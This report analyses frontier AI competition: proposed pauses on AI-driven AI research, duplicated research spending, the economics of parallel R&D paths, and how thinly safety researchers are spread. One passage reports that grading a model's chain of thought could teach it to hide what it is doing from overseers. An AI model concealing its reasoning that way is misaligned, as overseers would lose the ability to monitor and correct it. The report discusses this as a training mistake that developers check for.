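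In November Amodei instead asked Congress for a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on future ones. The proposed wait is at least four times as long, as one would expect if fear of rivals limits Anthropic's caution, although Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them.

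### How many developers have to agree?

A voluntary agreement is harder to reach when more developers have to consent to it. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 73% with three developers and 53% with six. These figures are only illustrative, because real developers watch one another and may be more willing to sign if others do.

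However, not every developer has to take part. If the signatories stopped for six weeks, only developers less than six weeks behind could catch up in that time at their usual speed. A longer slowdown has to include more developers. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, so an American slowdown of a year or two would probably let them catch up unless China joined in or export controls held its developers back.

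The six companies that signed the accord are a large part of the American frontier and include every American developer that Gul lists except Amazon. But no Chinese company signed it, and neither did Mistral. Another lineage at the frontier would make a six-week agreement harder to reach, because its developer would also have to sign, but a lineage a year behind would not.

A law would reduce this problem because Congress can bind American developers that would never have signed an agreement. Enforcing the law would still require inspectors for each developer, and it could not bind developers abroad.

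### Numbers, close rivals and China

Developers' explanations suggest that how close their rivals are matters more than how many they have. When Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", he measured it against the gap between American developers, who are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic's new policy also makes some stronger safeguards depend on whether the company has a clear lead. A developer two years ahead of everyone could delay for a long time and still be ahead, however many others were following it.

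The number of rivals probably still matters, because each additional one could be a close competitor or a careless one, but the evidence for this is indirect. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the number of developers has grown, but testing has also become more automated, governments have changed their priorities and models have become more dangerous. Comparing safety work then and now therefore can't show how much of any change is due to the number of rivals. A better study would track how long each developer tests its models as rivals catch up, fall behind or leave the market, but developers would have to publish much more about their testing.

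Competition between the United States and China is a separate source of pressure, and it does not seem to require a close race. Trump said the contest would have no "second place", and gave America's lead as a reason not to cooperate much with China on AI: "Why would I want to do anything?" Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Merging the American developers would relieve the pressure they put on one another, but the merged company would still have this reason to move quickly.

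## How much of frontier AI spending is duplicated?

Rival developers often pay to discover the same things. Nobody outside the companies can see how much their research overlaps, but a rough calculation suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spent between $1.5 billion and $8.7 billion in 2025 on computing that repeated one another's work. The range is wide because the share of repeated work is a guess, though the budgets are better known.

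### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the spending of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing for customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
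| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), with other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

The table has no separate row for training data. Developers generate some of it with their own models, and the computing for that counts as research computing. Payments to outside data suppliers probably fall under other costs.

Serving customers costs roughly the same in total however many developers share the work. If Anthropic closed, its customers would take their work elsewhere, and other developers would need roughly as many extra processors as Anthropic had used. Research spending can be duplicated, because any number of developers can use the same result. If Anthropic learns that a certain mixture of training data works badly, and OpenAI spends $10 million learning it again, the second $10 million buys little except confirmation,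 and so do the salaries of the people who designed the second experiment.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so if a developer split into two equal halves, each would progress half as fast. Together they would discover as much as before if they never found the same thing, and half as much if they always did. In this model, splitting a developer wastes resources only to the extent that the parts repeat each other's work.

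### Experiments cost more than final runs

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, accounts for a small part of spending on research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest pays for things like trial runs at various scales, generated training data, basic research and models that are never released.

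MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026, but not what their final runs had cost. Denain and Wu worked that out from the number of arithmetic operations used to train each released model:

cost = operations ÷ operations per processor-hour × price per processor-hour.

The Nvidia H800 processor can theoretically perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining achieves about 15–35% of this and that each processor-hour costs about $1.50 to $3. At 25% and $2, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations takes 3.4 million processor-hours and costs about $6.7 million. Denain and Wu matched each year's spending to the models released one quarter later, since developers pay for research months before a release.

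MiniMax's share is the least certain. Its video generator Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%. Even if the true shares were twice the estimates, final runs would take less than half of research computing at each of the three companies.

Every lineage needs its own final training run, but most of the spending goes to experiments, whose results developers could in principle share.

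### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, roughly half of it on research. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it is a poor measure of how much research Anthropic did.

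Epoch AI also estimated how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
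| SpaceX's AI arm | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

### A range for repeated research

The latest usable figures for the three leading developers' spending on research computing are from 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's spending at about $8 billion. Google does not publish a figure for DeepMind, but its parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion for a category that is mainly shared AI research, including staff. The calculation below assumes that between a quarter and half of this went on computing.

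| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion | Press reports |
| Google DeepMind | $4.2 billion | $8.4 billion | Assumption: 25% or 50% of Alphabet's figure |
| Total | $16.3 billion | $20.5 billion | Sum |
| Without the largest budget | $8.3 billion | $12.1 billion | Assumption: the largest developer's research is all new |
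| Without final runs | $7.5 billion | $10.9 billion | Assumption: final runs take 10%, as at OpenAI in 2024 |
| Repeated work | $1.5 billion | $8.7 billion | Assumption: 20% or 80% of the remainder is repeated |

The calculation leaves out the largest budget because somebody has to do the research once. Even if all three companies ran the same experiments, pooling their work would save only the two smaller budgets. Repeated work therefore makes up between 9% and 43% of their research computing.

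Secrecy suggests that the duplicated share is towards the higher end. When METR examined how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals that want the same information will have to find it for themselves. But leading models seem to differ in design, so some experiments must answer questions that only one developer has. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing, but measuring the overlap would require comparing several companies' records of their experiments.

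Including staff would raise the total considerably, since only $8 billion of OpenAI's $19 billion in research expenses in 2025 was for computing. Adding Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers would raise it further, as would updating it to 2026. If research computing has tripled at all three companies, as OpenAI planned for its total computing, the range becomes $4.5 billion to $26 billion. The increase may be smaller, because serving customers has probably taken a growing share of computing.

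Whether repeated research is a waste is a separate question, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed.

### Cheaper ways to catch up

A newcomer can often rediscover something for much less than it cost the first developer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. With the same processor, efficiency and price as in the example above, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million, about 2% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. Reinforcement learning uses processors less efficiently, which would raise the cost, while newer processors would lower it.

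A developer that already knew the right algorithms could therefore train a strong model quite cheaply. Finding those algorithms costs more, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some of this knowledge spreads through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1. But a follower still has to work out which ideas matter and spend months on a training run, while the leaders keep advancing. The leaders can also copy the follower's discoveries, especially if it publishes its models.

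Distillation may save more. Epoch AI's evidence weakly suggests that it can cut the computing needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. For example, Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as its smaller Chinese rivals MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation alone is unlikely to close the gap. The leaders could also make distillation harder by no longer selling access to their best models.

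If followers can skip many experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has large uncertainties.

A lineage some months behind the frontier costs far less than one at the frontier. MiniMax's total expenses were $314 million for nine months and Z.ai's were $312 million for six, compared with $9.7 billion for Anthropic over the year. Anthropic's expenses are higher partly because it serves many more customers.

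The cheapest ways to catch up also make a lineage less independent. By the earlier formula, where ρ is the correlation between failures, adding a second model lowers the chance of an uncaught failure by

(1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*).

For a given failure rate, protection is therefore proportional to 1 − ρ. Suppose a new lineage built through independent research would have a failure correlation (ρ) of 0.4 with the leader, and distillation would cut its cost to a third but raise ρ to 0.8. Distillation would then reduce 1 − ρ from 0.6 to 0.2, so the developer would get a third of the protection for a third of the price. If distillation raised ρ any further, the distilled lineage would be worse value than the independent one.

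Using a published method probably does less damage, because the newcomer still has its own data and graders, though it inherits any flaw in the method. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a developer has borrowed. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude. This could result from distillation or from training on AI-written text from the web.

### Who bears the cost?

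Customers already cover most of Anthropic's expenses. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Customers also benefit from competition. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and rivals' lower prices may have been part of the reason.

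Investors carry most of the financial risk. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, Anthropic proposed selling another 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. If a developer fails after years of repeating its rivals' experiments, its shareholders lose their money, but that loss does not in itself make anyone less safe.

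While a lab is repeating an experiment, nobody else can use the processors, electricity and researchers involved. OpenAI's data centres alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so a newcomer has to outbid rich companies for talent.

Processors currently seem harder to get than financing. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Processor rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter and paid significantly more for it than under its long-term contracts. Higher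 prices also affect universities, hospitals and safety researchers who rent the same processors.

Even so, the five developers in the table of computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10–15%. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, and to fields such as biology and robotics.

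OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 2.6 million H100s for research, or about 16% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. This assumes that Anthropic divided its processors between research and customers in the same way as its spending. If 9–43% of this research was repeated, as in the calculation above, the repetition used about 1.5–7% of the world's AI computing, a useful amount that could have gone to other purposes.

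Chipmakers can respond to demand by building more, so an extra lineage doesn't necessarily leave others short of processors permanently. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the supply of processors. If they started with 20% of the world's AI computing and continued to grow a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. A newcomer would then have to take many of its processors from existing lineages.

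## When are parallel research paths worth their price?

Having two developers work on the same problem may be worth the money, because one may succeed where the other fails. Economists use the term "parallel paths" for pursuing several approaches to one research goal at the same time. DuPont, for example, made 81 related compounds and took five of them into further experiments before it had nylon. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists studying military research worked out the conditions that make this strategy worthwhile, and AI lineages meet only some of them.

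### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, which advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel paths mainly for large technical advances where nobody knew which design was best and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. He later illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer (2011) retells and corrects in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

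Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the test shows the design is good, and finishing it then takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, but it finishes only one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one.

Let *q* be the chance that none of the prototypes is good. With *n* prototypes built at once,

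expected cost = 10*n* + 50 + 50*q* (in millions of dollars)

expected time = 40 + 30*q* (in months).

With one prototype, *q* is 0.6, so the aircraft costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two independent prototypes, *q* falls to 0.6², or 0.36, which lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because 24% of the time it saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design, which would cost $50 million more.

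A third prototype raises the cost to $90.8 million and cuts the time to 46.5 months, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay. If each month costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are cheapest, at $137.3 million including delay, compared with $138.8 million for two and $140.4 million for four. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND's researchers generally found that the benefit of another path fell quickly after the first three or four.

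### One design after another

Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out an obvious alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype at a time, finish it if it was good, and build another only if it was poor. With a limit of three, it would build 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 prototypes on average, which would take 39.2 months and cost $19.6 million. Finishing the chosen design would add $60.8 million and 26.5 months. The total of $80.4 million is less than any number of simultaneous prototypes would cost, but the aircraft would take 65.7 months.

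The two approaches can also be combined, by building two prototypes at once and two more only if both are poor. With Nelson's figures, this turns out better than any of the purely parallel plans:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
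| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |
| Two, then two more if needed | $83.7 million | 51.1 months | $134.8 million |

Scherer found much the same in a model of drug discovery in which each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of finding something worth $25,000 a year. If the company has to run all its experiments in one year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives it a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over two years and stop after a success, it should plan for up to 174, which raises its chance of success to 83%. Allowing a second year adds much more profit, but allowing a third and fourth adds little.

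Working in parallel therefore uses extra resources to get a result sooner. It makes most sense when the result would be very valuable and each month of delay would be a serious loss.

### When the prototypes are alike

Nelson assumed that one prototype's success told the Air Force nothing about another's. If the designers trained at the same schools and use the same engine, their prototypes may well be good or poor together. By the earlier formula, if the correlation between failures is ρ, the chance that both prototypes are poor is

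*q* = 0.6² + ρ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.24ρ.

At a correlation of 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The chance that both are poor is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.
2. The expected cost is 20 + 50 + 50 × 0.48 = $94 million.
3. The expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.48 = 54.4 months.
4. With delay at $1 million a month, the total is $148.4 million, slightly more than the $148 million for a single prototype.

The second prototype is no longer worth its cost. Ending up with a poor design instead of a good one adds $50 million and 30 months, or $80 million in all if each month is valued at $1 million. The second prototype lowers the chance of that by 0.24(1 − ρ), so it is worth 80 × 0.24(1 − ρ), or 19.2(1 − ρ) million dollars. Since it costs $10 million, it breaks even when ρ is about 0.48.

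That threshold depends heavily on the costs. If delay did not matter, the second prototype would be worthwhile only if it saved money, and the break-even correlation would fall to about 0.17. It would rise to 0.70 if a month's delay cost $3 million, and to 0.90 if a prototype cost only $2 million. So the cheaper the second path is, the more it can resemble the first and still be worthwhile. Many of the correlations between rival AI models' ordinary mistakes lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, a range that happens to include Nelson's threshold. But the threshold for AI depends on what a lineage costs and what its protection is worth.

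### Why competitors choose similar projects

The Air Force could tell its contractors to try different designs, but competing companies choose their own projects. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) argues that they will choose projects that are too similar. In the paper's model, society benefits only from the best result, whoever produces it, while each competitor wants to be the one to produce it because the winner gets most or all of the reward.

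For example, suppose two labs are pursuing a discovery worth $100 million, which they split if both succeed. The usual approach has a 40% chance of working, and it works either for both labs or for neither. An unusual approach has only a 20% chance, but its success doesn't depend on whether the usual one works.

| | Both use the usual approach | Lab B tries the unusual one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody succeeds | 40% | 52% |
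| Lab A's expected reward | $20 million | $36 million |
| Lab B's expected reward | $20 million | $16 million |

Society would gain $12 million if lab B switched to a different path, but lab B would lose $4 million, so it doesn't switch. Lab A would get all the benefit, because it would have to share the prize less often. A government could get lab B to switch by paying it a little over $4 million, much less than society would gain.

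Competition does produce some variety. In this example, lab B would switch without being paid if the unusual approach had more than a 25% chance of success, since a lab that succeeds alone keeps the whole prize. But lab B ignores the benefit to everyone else, so it rejects some unusual approaches that would be worth trying. Dasgupta and Maskin think the same is true of academics, who compete to be first, and conclude that their projects are "far too similar".

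Their model also predicts that competitors will spend too much on getting good results quickly and, in many cases, take too many risks. The model has only two competitors, and its strongest results need fairly specific assumptions about costs and how the chances of success vary. The result about similarity is more robust, because it also holds in a simpler version in which projects either succeed or fail and the winner does not take everything.

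### Too many entrants

The economist Pankaj Tandon argued in 1983 that rivalry can also draw too many firms into a field and cause excessive duplication. A newcomer counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although it takes part of that chance from its rivals.

Suppose that a discovery is worth $100 million, each lab has an independent 40% chance of making it, and each spends $15 million trying. A second lab raises the chance of success from 40% to 64%, which is worth $24 million. A third raises it to 78.4%, which is worth only $14.4 million, so society should want two labs. But if the successful labs share the $100 million, each of six labs can expect $15.9 million, which is more than it spends, so six will enter. Together they spend $90 million for about a 95% chance of making the discovery.

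If the labs could keep only half of the discovery's value, and customers and imitators got the rest, only two would enter, which is the right number. Scherer points out that inventions usually benefit society more than they benefit the inventor, which favours more parallel work than a company would choose. So we cannot tell from theory alone whether AI has too many developers. Dasgupta and Maskin likewise leave open whether markets spend too much on research overall.

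Some projects will duplicate others even if nobody imitates anybody. Scherer simulated 100 darts thrown at random at a board of 100 possible products, and about 36 landed on a product that another dart had already hit. Developers who aim for similar products will duplicate each other more, so a field can have too many projects without having enough variety among them.

### Four routes to an atomic bomb

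The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the standard example of parallel paths. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, a new element made in nuclear reactors. In May 1942 the project's lead scientists were considering three ways to separate uranium, as well as the reactor. According to the US Department of Energy (2010), they saw no clear front-runner and recommended pursuing all four methods as fast as possible. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, reasoned that unforeseen delays might easily make one method six months or a year slower than another, so dropping a method early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

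Conant's committee expected each method to cost about $100 million. The bills to the end of 1945, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, were mostly far higher:

| Method | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final stage of uranium enrichment |
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Middle stage of uranium enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Added in 1944 as the first stage |
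| Plutonium reactors at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb |
| Centrifuge | Not listed separately | Cancelled in November 1942 |

Together the four methods that reached production accounted for almost three quarters of the project's $1.9 billion.

By the spring of 1944 every method was in trouble. Neither uranium plant was producing enough, and in July tests confirmed that plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb that most of the designers had been working on. The project recovered partly because it had alternatives. A small group had been studying a backup design, implosion, and the laboratory now turned most of its effort to it. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, also suggested using thermal diffusion, a method the project had passed over in 1942, to enrich uranium slightly before the other plants enriched it further.

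Lenfle disputes the usual account of the project. Until 1944, the project's leaders treated the methods as competitors, and this approach nearly failed. They succeeded after they combined three of the methods into a single production line. They could do this because General Leslie Groves controlled all the plants and could order one to supply another, whereas rival AI developers have no common manager.

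Uranium and plutonium also made a good pair because they posed different problems. Scientists knew a fair amount about uranium-235 but found it hard to separate, while they knew almost nothing about plutonium except that it would be easy to separate. Both routes produced a working bomb by August 1945, so one was unnecessary in hindsight, but nobody could have said which in 1942.

Thermal diffusion was the best value. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued work on it in a small Navy programme, with a plant of about 100 columns. When Groves needed it, he gave a contractor 90 days to get a 2,142-column plant running, and in early 1945 the new plant was supplying the others. It cost less than 1% of the project's total budget. A path can evidently be a useful backup even if it stays small for years, provided that people can expand it quickly.

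This is one famous success, and nobody knows how many parallel projects failed or wasted money. Scherer notes that there is no systematic evidence even on how common the strategy is.

### Titan as insurance for Atlas

A decade later, the Air Force bought a second missile in case the first failed. Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, had such a thin skin that it needed gas pressure inside to keep its shape. Some engineers feared that its powerful engines would buckle the airframe. In October 1955 the Air Force hired the Martin Company to build Titan, which had two stages and a more conventional airframe, according to the National Park Service. Titan's builders could use suppliers that the Air Force had already hired as second sources for Atlas parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

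In 1956 the Air Force secretary, Donald Quarles, called the two missiles redundant and proposed dropping one, but the Air Force kept both. Schwiebert, a historian of the programme, put the cost of the Air Force's whole ballistic-missile effort at about $17 billion over ten years, which is only a loose upper limit on Titan's cost.

Atlas worked well enough that the Air Force did not need Titan I as a backup. Of Atlas's 576 launches up to 2004, many of them for space missions, 477 succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*. Titan I was on alert only from 1962 to 1965, the year the Air Force also retired Atlas as a missile. Titan was not a mistake just because the backup turned out to be unnecessary, as with fire insurance on a house that never burns down.

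However, Titan I covered only some of the risks. It had a different airframe, but Warren Museum's *Titan I* describes its very cold liquid propellants as a severe drawback that it shared with Atlas. The Air Force removed that weakness in Titan II, which used liquids that ignite on contact with each other. Titan II stayed on alert until 1987. The greatest benefit of the second path may therefore have been Titan II, which nobody had ordered in 1955.

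### Insurance against a hidden flaw

In Nelson's analysis, the Air Force wants one good aircraft and builds extra prototypes to find it. But someone who wants several AI lineages for safety wants to have a working model when another turns out to have a flaw. Some of Nelson's conclusions still apply. The value of a second path falls in proportion to its correlation with the first, and higher stakes justify more paths.

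Nelson's cost figures don't apply to a backup, which has to stay in service, because in his example the Air Force abandons all but one prototype after 20 months. Developing two designs to completion would cost about $180 million, $90 million more than developing one, instead of saving $2 million. If each finished aircraft had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that grounds it, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the second design would lower the chance of all the fighters being grounded from 10% to 5.5%. The Air Force would then break even only if losing all its fighters at once would cost $2 billion. Useful work by the second aircraft would offset part of its price, as revenue from a lineage's own customers offsets part of the lineage's cost.

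Testing can raise or lower the value of a parallel path. In Nelson's example, a second prototype is valuable because the Air Force can test both and learn which one is good. If the test revealed nothing, the Air Force might as well build one. A second AI lineage, however, is insurance against flaws that testing misses. If tests could find every flaw in a model, developers could fix them before release and would have less need of a second lineage.

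Scherer's cheaper plan, trying a second path only after the first has failed, works for some AI failures. If a model turns out to write bad contracts, lawyers can go back to drafting them while someone builds a better model. The plan works badly if hospitals or power companies depend on the model and cannot wait. A smaller lineage that people could expand in an emergency, like Abelson's thermal diffusion plant, might be a reasonable compromise. Its developer would need reserved processors and people who knew how to use them, and the model would have to be good enough to be worth expanding.

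Dasgupta and Maskin's argument about similarity is probably stronger for frontier AI. A developer that trained on unusual data might protect its rivals' customers from a shared flaw, but would earn little for it. Some companies would pay extra for a second model that fails differently, but the public would not, even though it would share the benefit. A government that wanted this protection should therefore fund lineages that differ from the leaders', and be wary of funding a national lineage that follows the leaders' methods.

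The argument for variety reverses if a failure does harm by itself, because a varied pair of lineages is then more likely to include a dangerous one. A poor fighter prototype can be left unused, so only the best result matters, but with AI the worst result may matter most.

This also weakens the case for taking risks. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a firm whose result could fall anywhere from 4 to 5, and a rival that can choose either the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6. If the rival chooses the wider range, the better of the two results rises on average from 4.67 to 4.89, and the worse one falls from 4.33 to 4.11. That helps a buyer who will pick the better of two fighter planes, but not someone who has to live with both results.

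### When arriving early is a cost

Nelson counted every month saved as a gain, but in Gan's model of the AI race, each month saved leaves one less month for safety research. In the fighter example, a second independent prototype saves $2 million and brings completion forward by 7.2 months. If finishing a month earlier caused more than about $280,000 of harm, the Air Force would be better off with one prototype. Trying designs one after another would be better still, because it costs the least and takes the longest.

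The Manhattan Project shows how a race can make haste seem sensible. Its leaders feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and Groves said that time was worth more than money. To save time, the project skipped pilot plants and went straight from laboratory research to full-size uranium plants. When the first electromagnetic units started up, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnets shorted out, and Groves had to shut the first set down. Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor research, also had the first experimental reactor built in the middle of Chicago without telling Groves or the committee in charge. A hurried review concluded that the reactor posed little danger, and it ran safely.

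A backup lineage can be several months behind the leader and still take over many tasks, with less risk of hurrying the leader. Nelson's argument for speed applies most directly to a developer trying to reach the frontier first, where extra speed is most likely to be dangerous.

Parallel paths are also a good bet in safety research, if the developers try different methods and share what they find. A reliable way to detect hidden goals in a model would be more useful next year than in five years, and most failed attempts to find one would harm nobody.

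## Are safety researchers and safety computing spread too thin?

Safety research is well suited to pursuing several approaches at once, but few people can do it, and every lineage needs some of them just to test and monitor its own models. At least one leading outside evaluator already has more work than it can take on. Most of the smaller developers seem to do little safety work, so they have probably drawn few researchers away from general safety research.

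### Work done once and work repeated

Some safety research only has to be done once. METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that would each take a person several hours, and Google DeepMind later used it to test its Gemini models. Anthropic and Meta have both used Cybench, a public collection of hacking challenges. These examples come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

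Other work has to be repeated for each lineage. Somebody has to run the tests on each new model, read through what it did, build a system to monitor it and write up the results. Some tests are useful to only one company. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which its rivals do not have.

Developers can still learn from a problem in another developer's lineage. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought (the notes a model writes while it works on a problem) of some released models. Such grading could teach a model to hide what it is doing in those notes. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training, so they could hardly have found this mistake, but once OpenAI had published it, other developers could check for the same mistake. The Index lists what looks like a similar bug in the training of Claude Opus 4.7.

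### A fixed need for each lineage

Suppose there are *S* safety researchers and *N* lineages, and each lineage needs *F* researchers for work that nobody else can do for it. The number left for general research is

*G* = *S* − *NF*.

The figures below are only illustrative. They assume 600 researchers, with 40 needed for each lineage.

| Lineages | Researchers tied to one lineage | Left for general research | Share of those left that one more lineage would take |
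|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 440 | 9% |
| 9 | 360 | 240 | 17% |
| 14 | 560 | 40 | 100% |

Each extra lineage needs the same number of people, so each takes a larger share of those who remain. General research also becomes more valuable as the number of lineages grows. For example, a better testing method that reduced *F* by a tenth would free 16 researchers if there were four lineages and 36 if there were nine.

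A new developer may bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. If it brings in *b* of them, *G* changes by *b* − *F*. If *F* is 40, a developer that brings in 50 new people adds 10 to general research, and one that brings in 10 takes away 30.

All this assumes that somebody does the safety work each lineage needs. If a developer skips that work, it takes no researchers away from general research, but the lineage is poorly tested.

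### How many researchers are there?

By a rough estimate, the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work, such as policy research.

Growth looks faster on a broader measure, the number of safety papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences. They accepted nine in 2019, or 0.3% of all their accepted papers. In 2026 two of the three accepted 999, or 8.3%. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a clear link to a specialised safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth has come from elsewhere, probably in large part from universities.

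These newer researchers may be of limited help with the work each lineage needs. Of the conference papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while only 55 were about testing for dangerous capabilities and 53 about monitoring. People outside a company also usually lack the access needed to examine a closed model in detail.

Most developers do not disclose how many safety researchers they employ. The Future of Life Institute asked all nine companies, and only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" technical staff working on immediate product safety. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical staff to safety and security suggests that the leading developers' safety teams are much larger.

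Published research and outside testing show the differences better. The table gives each company's overall score in the July 2026 Index, which averages grades from seven experts, and the number of technical safety papers the company published from 2023 to May 2026. The last column lists the outside organisations that, according to the Index, tested the company's main model before release.

| Developer | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety papers | Outside testers named |
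|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and five others |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | None |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 4 | None |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | None |
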